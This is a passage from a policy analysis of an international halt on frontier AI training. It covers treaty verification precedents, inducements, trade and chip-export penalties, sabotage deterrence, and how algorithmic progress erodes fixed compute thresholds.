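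Researchers also disagree about limiting connections between chips. Scher and Thiergart consider such limits one of the most promising ways to start quickly. Baker and colleagues believe that methods that only distinguish training from inference are too crude to verify most rules. They would be right about an agreement that regulated how companies train, but to verify a simple ban on large runs, inspectors may only need to know that a group of chips could not have taken part in one.

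### Two weapons treaties, with and without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention, which governments began signing in 1972, bans an entire class of weapons but does not provide for inspections. A government that suspects a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Soviet leaders signed the convention and then greatly expanded their programme under the cover of Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation.

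In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected the truth but could not enter the city to prove it, and some respected American scientists found the Soviet explanation plausible. The West learned the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. President Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the military had caused the outbreak.

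The Soviet programme employed tens of thousands of people, many times more than OpenAI credited on GPT-4, yet stayed largely secret for about fifteen years. This is strong evidence against relying mainly on whistleblowers in a closed society. The Soviet Union did not protect whistleblowers, and a treaty with regular private interviews might work better, but the governments that most need monitoring may be the least willing to allow such interviews.

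Governments later tried to add inspections to the convention. In 2001 the United States rejected the draft, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would expose the secrets of American drug companies and defence laboratories. AI companies would make the same objection, which is why so much of the technical work aims to let inspectors check a fact without seeing the data behind it.

Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, declare their weapons and factories, and the treaty's own inspectors confirm the declarations and watch the destruction. By July 2023 the inspectors had verified the destruction of every declared stockpile, more than 72,000 tonnes. Chemical companies supported the treaty and accept routine visits to their plants. Any member can also demand a surprise inspection anywhere in another member's territory, though no government is known to have done so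 in the treaty's first 25 years. Governments may have feared embarrassment if they found nothing, or retaliatory inspections of their own sites. In an AI treaty, a surprise inspection would have to rely on cameras and records, because an operator can stop a training run in seconds.

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus, and inspectors oversaw the removal and destruction of about 1,300 tonnes of declared chemicals. In 2017 Syrian forces used sarin again and killed more than 80 people in the town of Khan Shaykhun. The Assad government had declared 27 sites, but after it fell, the inspectors' organisation suspected that the programme had involved more than 100.

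## Dealing with countries that stay out or break the rule

The inspectors could show that Syria had cheated, but they could not punish it. In April 2017 the United States fired 59 cruise missiles at the airbase it said was used for the Khan Shaykhun attack. Russia vetoed a UN Security Council resolution condemning the chemical attack. Syrian forces kept using chemical weapons, and in 2021 members of the Chemical Weapons Convention suspended Syria's right to vote at their meetings.

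A halt on AI training would need penalties that hurt more than a lost vote and carry less risk than missiles. It would also need ways to attract countries that never joined. In the assurance game, a joint halt is worth 15 to Country B. If its leaders think that being the only one still training would be worth 30, other countries have to close the gap, either by offering something for joining or by making it costly to carry on:

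15 + inducements > 30 − penalties

### Inducements

Access to AI is the obvious incentive to offer countries for joining. A halt on training still allows countries to run existing models, so members can share those models and the chips to run them. Under the draft treaty on the If Anyone Builds It website, only parties could own or operate AI chips that could be dangerous without supervision. MIRI also proposes giving members access to shared computing clusters and having wealthy members pay part of poorer members' monitoring costs. The sums need not be large, since the International Atomic Energy Agency's regular budget is somewhat over 400 million euros a year, less than a fifth of what Tarn would pay for its chips.

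*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement", modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, that would give countries advanced chips in return for assurances that others could verify. The agreement relies on countries having a lot to lose by staying out, as would a country like Malaysia, which earns money by hosting chips and cannot make its own. The paper acknowledges that big importers such as Saudi Arabia might resent the conditions. China might object too, although the agreement would at least give it a way to regain access to the best chips.

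A country can use shared technology for the very purpose the sharing was meant to prevent. India made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. Chips sent abroad for inference could likewise end up in a training run. Offering remote access to chips in the supplier's own country is safer, but the supplier can then cut off that access. The American order that took Anthropic's best models off the market in June 2026 restricted foreign access, even for allies such as Canada, as Schneider (2026) recounts in *Emergency Pod*. Governments that remember this will put less value on an American promise of permanent access.

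Security guarantees address the fear that a rival will use its AI to dominate others. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) argues that the United States would benefit from reassuring its rivals, because a preventive war with a country of similar strength would do extreme damage even to the United States. Guarantees are hard to believe because they are easy to give. Ukraine gave up the Soviet nuclear weapons on its territory after Russia, the United States and Britain promised in 1994 to respect its borders, and Russia invaded twenty years later. A promise that others can check, such as leaving chips switched off under inspection, would be more credible.

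Inducements can also reward countries for being difficult. In 1994 the United States promised North Korea two power reactors and 500,000 tonnes of fuel oil a year if it froze its plutonium programme. The freeze lasted about eight years, during which North Korea secretly worked on enriching uranium. Eight years would be a long time in AI, so a similar bargain might still be worth making, although it would not tempt a government that expects superintelligence to give it lasting power over everyone else.

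### How the Montreal Protocol made joining pay

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phased out CFCs and other chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. CFCs cooled refrigerators, propelled aerosols and cleaned electronics. A country outside the treaty could have gone on making them and taken over the markets that members gave up. The treaty's trade rules prevented this in stages:

1. From 1990, members stopped importing the chemicals from non-members, so producers outside the treaty lost those customers.
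2. From 1993, members stopped exporting the chemicals to non-members, so countries that made none had fewer places to buy them.
3. Also from 1993, members stopped importing listed products that contained the chemicals, such as refrigerators and car air conditioners.
4. Non-members that could show they were obeying the limits anyway were exempt.

Every new member shrank the market outside. The coalition model shows why this matters. Suppose, as before, that each country that halts loses 5 and gives every country 2. Now each member also restricts trade with outsiders, and each outsider loses 0.8 for every member that does so.

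| Members already in | An outsider's payoff if it stays out | Its payoff if it joins |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.6 | 3 |
| 4 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 6 | 7.2 | 9 |
| 9 | 10.8 | 15 |

A modest trade penalty and a modest inducement together bring every country into the coalition, which neither would do alone. Without trade restrictions, the coalition stops growing at three countries. With them, a fourth country still prefers to stay out, but only by 0.6. If the founders offer it slightly more than that, it joins, and every remaining country then does better by joining too.

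The model assumes that members can restrict trade at no cost to themselves. This was nearly true for CFCs, because the restrictions protected members' companies from competitors outside the treaty. That made the threat believable, and members rarely had to carry it out. South Korea, a big exporter of electronics and cars, joined in 1992, largely because it feared the restrictions. Taiwan could not join but cut its use of the chemicals anyway. By 2009 every member of the United Nations had ratified the treaty.

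The protocol had other advantages that a halt would lack. Substitutes were coming, and DuPont, the largest CFC producer, expected to sell them. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that, even if no other country acted, phasing out CFCs would cost the United States about $21 billion and bring more than $1 trillion in benefits, mostly by preventing skin cancer. By contrast, neither country in the assurance game would gain by stopping alone.

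Money also helped persuade countries to join the Montreal Protocol. China and India at first refused. In 1990 members created a fund to pay developing countries' costs. It would have $160 million for the first three years, or $240 million if China and India joined, which they did by 1992. Developing countries also got ten extra years to comply. When Russia announced in 1995 that it would miss its deadline, the other members restricted its CFC exports, and donors paid to close its factories, which stopped production at the end of 2000.

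Nobody can say exactly how much each factor contributed. The substitutes probably explain why the limits became so strict, while the trade rules and the fund probably explain why so many countries accepted them.

Parts of this would carry over to AI. A ban on selling chips to non-members would be equivalent to the export ban on CFCs, and easier to apply because fewer companies make chips. MIRI also wants members to ban imports of AI services that non-members develop, much as the protocol banned refrigerators from non-members. The protocol's members considered also banning goods made with CFCs but not containing them, such as circuit boards, but decided in 1993 that this was not practicable. An AI treaty would face the same problem on a larger scale. A holdout could use a forbidden model at home to design drugs or write software, and customs officers could not detect this by inspecting the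 products.

### Climate clubs

Yale economist William Nordhaus tested a simpler penalty in *Climate Clubs* (2015). Members of his club charge a minimum carbon price at home and put the same tariff on everything they import from outsiders. A uniform tariff is easier to administer than one based on carbon content, and it costs outsiders more.

In a simulation of 15 regions, the only coalitions that were stable without a tariff did almost nothing. At a carbon price of $25 a tonne, a tariff of around 2% on regions that stayed out brought in nearly every region. A price of $50 needed a tariff closer to 5%. At $100, even a 10% tariff fell well short of full participation. Small penalties can support a modest obligation, but the penalty has to grow with the cost of the obligation, and at some point members are no longer willing to pay for it.

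A halt would probably be a heavy burden for the United States and China, and a light one for countries that could not train a large model anyway. Nordhaus also assumed that outsiders would not retaliate. In April 2025 the United States raised its tariffs on most Chinese goods to 145%. China responded with tariffs of 125% and limits on exports of rare earths, metals that American manufacturers need for magnets and electronics. Within five weeks both governments had cut their tariffs sharply. A uniform tariff could push a small exporter into joining a halt, but China has shown that it can withstand a much higher one.

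### Chips as leverage

Chip controls are a narrower measure that directly targets the banned activity. Anthropic's Chhabra (2025) told a Senate committee that chips and the tools to make them are the "most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a later version of MIRI's draft treaty, would have members refuse almost all sales of AI chips and chipmaking machines to non-members. Members could normally sell chips to each other, but sales of machines would need the unanimous approval of the treaty's council even between members. This is because a chip is useful for only a few years, while a country that built a factory and then left the treaty could go on making chips for much longer. Non-members could still rent monitored chips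 inside member countries, and the coalition could withdraw that permission to increase the pressure on them.

These controls are expensive for the countries that use them. The Biden administration knew in 2022 that its controls could hurt Nvidia's sales and that it would have to force allies to comply, according to The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025). When Washington later required licences for the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market, the company took a multibillion-dollar loss on unsold stock (*U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, 2026). McFaul estimates in *How To Manage Tech Competition with China* (2026) that a complete break would cost the US economy over $1 trillion in sales in a decade. China can also retaliate, and Triolo's *Rethinking the Small Yard High Fence* points to its restrictions on critical minerals and rare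 earths.

So far, Washington has used the controls mainly to stay ahead. In October 2026 the philosopher Simon Goldstein and the law professor Peter Salib proposed, in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, using them to get an agreement. They argue that Beijing will never accept a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place, so Washington should offer a mutual deal and be ready to throttle trade if China refuses. An opinion piece on Townhall in May 2026 argued that the first American-Chinese talks on AI, held in Geneva in 2024, failed because Washington lacked the leverage it now has.

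A standing control on chips, which applies whatever China does, gives China no reason to join a halt. A threat to cut off chips only if China refuses to join counts as a penalty in the inequality above, and the United States loses nothing unless China refuses anyway and it has to carry out the threat. In the example, the threatened loss has to be worth more than 15 to Country B.

Washington already restricts much of what it could threaten to withhold from China, or China no longer wants it. The November rule on remote access has restricted the rentals that Chinese companies valued most. In December 2025 Trump allowed Nvidia to sell better chips to China in return for 25% of the revenue, but Beijing reportedly planned to limit purchases, according to FDD's *Rolling Back Export Controls, U.S. Offers China Powerful AI Chips* (2025). To make the threat work, Washington would probably have to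 offer to lift restrictions it has just imposed.

Beijing would also have to believe the threat and the promise. Perry World House's *A Strategy of Extraction* argues that the administration's deal-making contradicts its commitment to strict controls. The National Interest's *Washington's Willingness to Sell New Chips Shows China's Growing Strength* (2025) attributes the December decision to fear of trade disruption. If Chinese officials agree, they may conclude they can outlast the next threat too. And a mutual deal requires Washington to slow its own companies, which the current administration has refused to do.

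### Whether pressure speeds up China's chip industry

Jensen Huang and others in the industry argue that tighter export controls only push China to become self-reliant sooner, and that the United States would do better to keep China dependent on American chips. In *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory*, Schiffer (2026) believes that export controls can no longer determine who leads in AI.

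The opposing case is that China is trying to replace American chips anyway and finding it difficult. ChinaFile's *Chips and Soybeans* notes that China's internet regulator was already telling companies not to buy from Nvidia in autumn 2025. In ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*, former White House official Chris McGuire sees signs that the controls are working and thinks AI chips are harder to copy than other products China has learned to make. Washington also has unused options. American and allied companies still service chipmaking machines in China, which speeds up China's own progress, and existing export rules could restrict this, according to Chiu (2026) in *Washington’s Overlooked Leverage Over China’s Chip Ambitions*.

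Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December 2026, allows a rough test of the argument. Rhodium, a research firm, modelled how many times more compute the United States would have than Chinese companies could use:

| American policy | 2027 | 2030, if China's chip output grows slowly | 2030, if it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| A deal that lets Chinese companies rent from large American cloud providers | 7× | 5× | 3× |
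| Strict enforcement of controls | 12× | 17× | 5× |

If Huang is entirely right, China's output grows quickly under strict controls and slowly under a deal, and the American lead in 2030 is fivefold either way. If he is only partly right, strict controls leave a larger lead than a deal would. The self-reliance argument therefore does not show that controls fail to slow China down.

It works better as an argument about bargaining power. Under strict controls and fast growth, most of China's compute in 2030 would run on Chinese chips that no foreign government could switch off. Under a deal, much of it would be in American data centres, where the United States could monitor or withdraw it. A government that wants the longest lead might therefore choose a different policy from one that wants to bring China into a halt, even if both agreed on every number in the table. Rhodium expects a muddled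 mix of the two policies.

### Laws that reach abroad

A country can also put pressure on holdouts through its own laws, starting with rules for its own nationals. In October 2022 the United States required Americans to get a licence before helping to make advanced chips in China, and some American engineers left their jobs at Chinese companies almost at once. A similar rule could stop Tarn's engineers from joining the rival in Country B, but it would not affect engineers who are citizens of Country B.

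Rules on products reach further. Under the foreign direct product rule, the United States claims authority over goods that companies make abroad with American technology. Nearly every advanced chip factory uses American machines, so the rule covers most of the world's advanced chips. After the US government used it against Huawei in 2020, TSMC stopped taking Huawei's orders, and Huawei's revenue fell by almost 30% the following year. In 2023 Huawei brought out a phone with an advanced chip from China's SMIC. Together, these events suggest how powerful the rule is and how long its effect lasts. The November 2026 rule tightened Chinese chip designers' access to foreign factories again.

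The threat of losing access to a market can be just as persuasive. In 2014 the French bank BNP Paribas agreed to pay the United States nearly $9 billion for handling payments involving Sudan, Iran and Cuba, because losing access to dollars would have been worse. Governments could cut off their banks and customers from any company that takes part in a banned training run or rents out chips for one. On 23 November 2026 the US Commerce Department put Megaspeed and six other south-east Asian entities on its export blacklist. Such measures work against businesses that need foreign customers, but not against a secret government project that doesn't need them.

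Allies may resist these laws as strongly as rivals do. In June 1982 President Reagan tried to stop a Soviet gas pipeline by forbidding European companies to supply equipment based on American technology. Britain and France ordered their companies to honour the contracts, and Reagan dropped the ban within five months. Since 2021, China has had rules that let it forbid companies to obey foreign sanctions. A treaty helps because members that have agreed to the controls are less likely to order their companies to defy them.

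### Sanctions and the MIRI ladder

If a country carries on regardless, Scher and colleagues' draft agreement provides a ladder of enforcement:

1. A member complains. The accused government has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself.
2. If the council finds a violation, it can demand more monitoring, require the country to give up hardware or call for sanctions.
3. Members restrict trade, freeze assets, ban visas or appeal to the UN Security Council.
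4. As a last resort, they take "protective actions", such as sabotaging the project by computer, seizing the chips or bombing the data centre.

In an emergency, members may go straight to the last step. Any action must be necessary and proportionate, and it must stop once the threat is over. The attacker must explain publicly what it is targeting and what would end the attack. Each member promises not to treat such an attack on itself as aggression.

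A country may leave the agreement with 12 months' notice, but in that time it must remove or disable its large chip clusters and its chipmaking equipment. Even then, it remains a possible target. The provision is much harsher than its precedents, and governments that are unsure about joining would notice it.

The ladder is also easier to use against third countries than against the two founders, the United States and China. They would be the council's only members at first, and surprise inspections would need its unanimous approval, so either could block an inspection of itself. In the earlier draft, a council of 15 approves inspections by majority vote. The newer text relies instead on the two governments' own intelligence services.

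The evidence on sanctions is mixed. Gary Hufbauer and colleagues examined 204 cases from the First World War onwards and judged about a third to be at least partly successful. The rate was around half when the goal was a modest change of policy. Halting AI training would be a much bigger change for a country with a serious AI programme. MIRI cites North Korea as a good example of how the world can respond to a holdout, but sanctions failed to stop its nuclear programme, and it has tested six nuclear weapons since 2006.

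Force has a poor record of permanently ending nuclear programmes. Stuxnet, the computer worm that the United States and Israel reportedly used against Iran, destroyed roughly a thousand centrifuges, but Iran recovered within months. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and Iraq responded with a much larger secret programme. After Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, Iran suspended its cooperation with inspectors, who could no longer account for about 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. Delay may be enough if a halt to AI training needs to last only a few more years, but the attacker may know less about what the target country does afterwards.

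The legal basis for a strike is weak. The UN Charter permits self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Many lawyers also accept a strike against an attack that is about to happen, but a training run that might produce a dangerous model months later is far from an imminent attack. The Security Council unanimously condemned Israel's 1981 strike. Scher and colleagues' draft says that self-defence may require pre-emptive action against superintelligence, but a country that stays out has not agreed to this, and the Charter overrides any treaty that conflicts with it. The Security Council could authorise force if no permanent member vetoed it.

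### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang expect rivals to restrain one another without a treaty. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang founded the data company Scale AI.

A state that sees a rival close to superintelligence expects either to be dominated or to suffer if the rival loses control of it, so it has a strong reason to disable the project. It can start by spying, then have insiders or hackers quietly sabotage the training run. If that fails, it can openly launch a cyberattack on the data centre's cooling or power supply and, in the extreme case, fire missiles at the data centre. Each side knows the other can do this, so neither tries to race ahead. Hendrycks,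 Schmidt and Wang regard this standoff as the default between great powers. They dismiss a voluntary moratorium because they expect states to break any treaty that has neither verification nor the threat of force behind it.

The threat works only before the project succeeds. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) compares AI with a nuclear standoff, in which a first strike pays only if destroying the enemy's arsenal is worth more than a certain amount:

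threshold = (*I* + (1 − π) × *D*) ÷ π

Here *I* is the cost of the attack, *D* the damage from retaliation and π the chance that the strike prevents it. With *I* = 10, *D* = 1,000 and π = 10%, the threshold is 9,100. If *D* doubles, the threshold rises to 18,100, so more destructive weapons make a first strike less attractive. This restraint disappears in the paper's AI race, because the winner dominates so completely that nobody can retaliate afterwards. Sabotage therefore has to come before someone wins, and *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) points out that a stable standoff requires each side to see what the other is doing and be able to stop it. Verifying a halt would require much the same abilities.

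Escalation is the most serious objection. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if AI projects became very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, missiles would be the only threat left. A government that wanted to keep that threat credible might then fire on a data centre in a nuclear-armed country. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want formal understandings that nobody will fortify data centres, but companies already have to defend theirs against ordinary hackers and thieves.

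It is also unclear where each country's limits lie. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) asks how escalatory an attack on AI infrastructure would be, and whether AI companies and scientists would be lawful targets in a war. It also warns that AI could make it impossible to say with confidence who carried out an attack.

Mistakes are likely because large training runs are often interrupted. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips in 2024, it recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. At the same rate per chip, Tarn's 100,000 chips would have one about every half hour. A government could easily mistake a run of bad luck for sabotage, or overlook real sabotage. Sabotage has to be noticed to deter anyone, but a government that notices it may retaliate.

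An attacker can also hit the wrong building. Suppose ten of 1,000 sites of a suspicious size hide banned runs. A method that detects 90% of the hidden runs and wrongly flags 5% of the other sites will produce nine correct alarms and about 50 false ones. In 2003 the United States and its allies invaded Iraq over weapons programmes that no longer existed. Inspectors can clear up a false alarm easily, which is a good reason to prefer a treaty with inspections to a standoff without them.

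### A small holdout and a nuclear-armed one

If a country with no chip industry and no nuclear weapons owned 20,000 H100s and refused to join, it would need about 450 days for a run like Tarn's. That would leave time to offer it access to shared models, cut off new chips, threaten its banks and negotiate. Its chips would also age without replacement. With the United States and China both in the coalition, hardly any such country could hold out for long, and force would seldom be necessary. The exception is when the threshold is very low, because the same 20,000 chips could exceed the 10^24 FLOP limit in MIRI's drafts in about 35 hours, before the government had to acknowledge a complaint.

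Nuclear weapons make a country dangerous to attack, but they do not help it make chips. Nuclear-armed Pakistan and North Korea would be almost as exposed to a chip embargo as the small holdout. Covert sabotage might also remain possible. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* mentions American cyber sabotage of North Korea's nuclear programme, which neither started a war nor ended the programme.

China has nuclear weapons and its own chip industry, so the coalition could slow its progress but probably could not stop it. Bombing its data centres would risk the kind of catastrophe a halt is meant to prevent. The United States would be at least as hard to coerce. Scher and Thiergart imagine a scenario in which an American company automates most remote work and China threatens war unless the United States slows down. The two countries avoid war through an agreement under which China mainly monitors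 American data centres and perhaps receives older models or a share of the economic gains.

The most credible penalty against either of these countries is for the other to start training again. If Country A restarts Tarn's run as soon as it catches Country B cheating, Country B gets zero instead of the 30 it hoped to gain by training alone. It would have had 15 by keeping its promise. This penalty requires no military force, and international law generally allows a country to suspend a treaty that the other side has seriously broken. But it also restarts the race, and it comes too late if Country B finishes its model before anyone notices.

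## Keeping the halt effective as less compute is needed

A halt can fail even if no government cheats, because the same amount of compute produces a more capable model every year. Governments use compute as a stand-in for capability, so if the compute threshold stays fixed, a permitted run will eventually produce the kind of model the halt was supposed to prevent. By then, many more countries and companies, and perhaps some small groups, will be able to carry out such a run.

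In early December 2026 Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, each took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and many took far less (机器之心, *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型*, 2026). Grok 4 had taken about 5 × 10^26 FLOP in 2025. A ban on runs above 10^26 FLOP, the threshold in Hawley and Blumenthal's bill, would not have covered most of those Claude models.

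### Why a fixed threshold weakens

The halt becomes less effective mostly because training methods improve, so reaching a given ability takes less compute each year. Researchers call this algorithmic progress, although Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* argues that much of it comes from better data rather than new algorithms.

Better chips matter less for the rule itself, because a limit in FLOP is the same on any chip. But they do the same work in a smaller building with less electricity, which makes a hidden site harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten add that developers are learning to train over slow connections, so a run could be spread over many small sites.

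Anyone can build on models that are already public instead of starting from scratch. According to *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), the weights of the largest open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Someone who has the weights can refine the model with little compute or train a smaller one to imitate it. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, an early imitation that kept 97% of the original model's abilities using 3% of the training compute.

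Barnett, who works at MIRI, points out that a model that needs 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train may need only a few to run. If somebody trained a dangerous model, governments would have to monitor inference on small clusters too, and they could not be sure that a rival had deleted every copy. If the model could do AI research, it could also improve training methods through inference alone, which a halt on training permits.

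### How fast methods improve

Estimates of algorithmic progress differ by more than a factor of ten. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay revised in February 2026, lists three estimates of a three- to fourfold improvement a year. Newer estimates are higher. Epoch AI's best guess is about tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) also gives a median of about tenfold, but its individual results range from twofold to 400-fold, and it calls the method "quite unreliable". MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives the highest overall estimate.

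Researchers usually choose a level of ability, find the models that reached it with the least compute, and measure how fast that minimum falls. Companies rarely publish their training compute, so the estimated trend may depend on a handful of models. MIRI's figure also describes followers matching what a leader has already done, which is easier than doing it first. It is therefore more relevant to someone trying to recreate a 2026 model during a halt than to someone trying to go beyond it.

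The falling price of using AI is a separate trend, and it does not show how fast a limit on training loses its effect. The price users pay for a finished model to reach a given benchmark score partly reflects cheaper chips and competition between sellers. *The Price of Progress* (2025) tries to remove those influences by looking only at open models and dividing out the fall in hardware prices. The remaining decline is about threefold a year, but it is still in the cost of running models, not training them.

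### Sixteen chips and a frontier model

MIRI's draft treaty leaves clusters of up to 16 H100s unmonitored. At half their full speed, slightly better than the 40% assumed for Tarn, they would need about 2,000 years for a run the size of Grok 4's:

16 × 10^15 × 0.5 = 8 × 10^15 operations a second

5 × 10^26 ÷ (8 × 10^15) ≈ 6.3 × 10^10 seconds ≈ 2,000 years

If methods improve threefold a year, the compute needed falls by a factor of 3^7, or about 2,200, in seven years. The sixteen chips could then produce the same result in about a year.

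McCandlish's disclosure suggests starting from 10^26 FLOP instead, which would take the cluster about 400 years today. At Epoch AI's best guess of tenfold progress, the wait before a one-year run is enough shrinks to 2.6 years:

years of waiting = ln(years of computing needed today) ÷ ln(yearly improvement)

| Yearly improvement in methods | Wait for a 5 × 10^26 FLOP result | Wait for a 10^26 FLOP result |
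|---|---|---|
| 50× (top of Epoch AI's range) | 1.9 years | 1.5 years |
| 10× (its best guess) | 3.3 years | 2.6 years |
| 3× (older estimates) | 6.9 years | 5.4 years |
| 2× (bottom of its range) | 11 years | 8.6 years |
| 1.5× (research slows sharply) | 19 years | 15 years |

The wait for a 10^26 result depends much more on the rate of research progress than on the size of the original run. Slowing progress from threefold to 1.5-fold a year adds more than nine years to the wait, while making the original run five times larger adds a year and a half.

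The calculation is too pessimistic in one respect, because today's largest models would not fit in the memory of sixteen H100s during training. The chips have about 1.3 terabytes of fast memory between them, and training a model takes several times as much memory as its weights occupy. Barnett mentions limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters as a possible safeguard. Developers would also need compute for experiments before the final run.

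A hidden government site is the more urgent worry. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that detection of undeclared sites breaks down below roughly 10,000 H100s. Tarn's 90-day run needs ten times as many, but once training methods have improved tenfold, 10,000 chips can match it in the same time. That improvement would take one year at Epoch AI's best-guess rate, or about two years if methods improve threefold a year.

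### Whether a halt slows research by itself

Some evidence suggests that methods improve quickly only while training runs keep growing. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the progress between 2017 and 2023 to two changes that reduce the compute needed by a larger factor in larger runs. These were the switch from an older design, the LSTM, to the transformer that language models now use, and a better balance between model size and the amount of data. In small experiments, the transformer's advantage over the LSTM was 6.3-fold at 10^15 FLOP and 26-fold at 3 × 10^16. If this pattern holds, small clusters gain less than assumed in the table, and a halt would prevent the largest gains.

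A University of Chicago team likewise found that the biggest past advances needed a lot of compute to develop and test (*How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, Epoch AI). *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) includes this link in its forecast, so when compute grows more slowly, methods also improve more slowly.

The transformer experiments used at most 10^18 FLOP, and their results for large models are extrapolated across five orders of magnitude. Recent progress also counts against the idea. Epoch AI observes that models improved over the preceding year without much growth in training compute, and credits better data. The Claude figures show the same pattern. A halt would also leave developers with plenty of chips. Under a limit of 10^24 FLOP, Tarn's 100,000 chips could do more than 1,200 runs of the largest permitted size in a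 year. A halt would probably slow research somewhat, but relying on the bottom row of the table would be rash.

### Lowering the threshold and restricting research

The obvious response is to lower the threshold as methods improve. MIRI's draft starts at 10^24 FLOP, a hundred times below 10^26. That margin would last about four years if methods improved threefold a year, and two years if they improved tenfold a year. If a treaty began with Al Ramiah and colleagues' limit of 10^25 FLOP and lowered it tenfold a year, the limit would reach 10^20 after five years, an amount a single H100 can perform in just over two days.

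Each reduction extends the rule to more organisations that have no interest in superintelligence, such as university laboratories and hospitals that train models on scans. It also makes enforcement more expensive. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 10,000 to 30,000 data centres that use more than 0.1 megawatts, enough to power 100 H100s. Inspectors could not visit all of them frequently.

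Restricting research would slow the decline in the compute needed for training. Barnett thinks some restrictions would be necessary if governments wanted to hold back AI for more than a few months. He would target work that makes general-purpose AI more capable or helps people train it across scattered sites. Governments could keep track of the relatively few researchers who can advance the frontier and interview them regularly about their work.

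Restricting research would be the most intrusive part of a halt. Ideas are harder to control than chips, which need factories and electricity, because an idea can come from a conversation. Governments would have to tell scientists what they may not study or publish, which courts in some countries would strike down. Researchers could move to a country that refuses to cooperate, and a state that keeps inspectors out of its military data centres is very unlikely to open its classified laboratories. Interviews would also become much less useful if AI models did the research, since there might be no human researchers to question.

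The line between dangerous and useful research is hard to draw too. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) concede this for their own proposal, which would limit the compute companies spend on research instead of forbidding topics. Companies would log every job on their chips, sort the jobs by purpose, and publish totals checked by an independent auditor. Work that improved both safety and capabilities would count towards the limit. In their example, a company that spends 64% of its compute on making models more capable would move most of that share to serving customers and to safety research.

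Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, by a year. They think a year is most likely too short and would use it to arrange something more durable. Such a cap would suit a treaty because inspectors already in the data centres could check it without following scientists around. Like most inspection, though, these checks would miss work on undeclared chips.

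### Capping chips and electricity

Governments could limit the growth of compute by capping chip production, which two of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include. Such a cap would be comparatively easy to enforce because there are so few factories, and it would keep new chips out of hidden sites. It would not affect the roughly 20 million AI chips that already exist. A long public debate might also add to the problem, since Barnett warns that governments expecting a ban could stockpile chips beforehand.

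Anyone with access to a data centre's meter can check whether it is keeping to a cap on electricity use. Under the 20-megawatt limit in Sanders's data centre bill, a new site could run about 20,000 H100s, which would take 450 days to complete Tarn's run, or 45 days after a tenfold improvement in methods. Newer chips that do more work per watt would shorten that further, and several sites might share a run.

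Miotti and Aguirre would instead limit how fast a cluster may compute, so developers could not use better chips to get around the limit. Miotti and colleagues set the maximum at 10^19 operations a second, the full speed of 10,000 H100s. At that speed, a training run that used all 10^27 FLOP they permit would take more than three years. Aguirre allows ten times the speed, so the same run could finish in under four months.

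Like a supply embargo, caps on hardware production would restrict inference and reduce the makers' income. They are therefore easier to defend in a halt of two or three years than in one of fifteen.

### Measuring ability instead of compute

Governments care about a model's ability, so a limit on compute weakens as less compute is needed for the same ability. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 22 November 2026) proposed a way to measure ability more directly. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next fragment of a text it has not seen. A model with a perplexity of 2 is on average as unsure as if it were choosing between two equally likely fragments. Researchers usually quote the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss, and a lower loss is better.

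OpenAI measures its models' loss on internal code that it keeps out of training. *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (The Rupture Brief, 2026) reports that this loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, and that models began solving open mathematical problems once it had fallen to about 0.76. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at around 0.68 to 0.70, as quoted in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026). He wants developers to agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and not to cross the first limit until they reach a definite milestone in monitoring AI, such as a successor to today's practice of reading a model's written reasoning.

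A limit on loss would not need lowering every year, because loss falls whether models improve through more chips or better methods. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes one supporter who prefers it to a compute limit for this reason.

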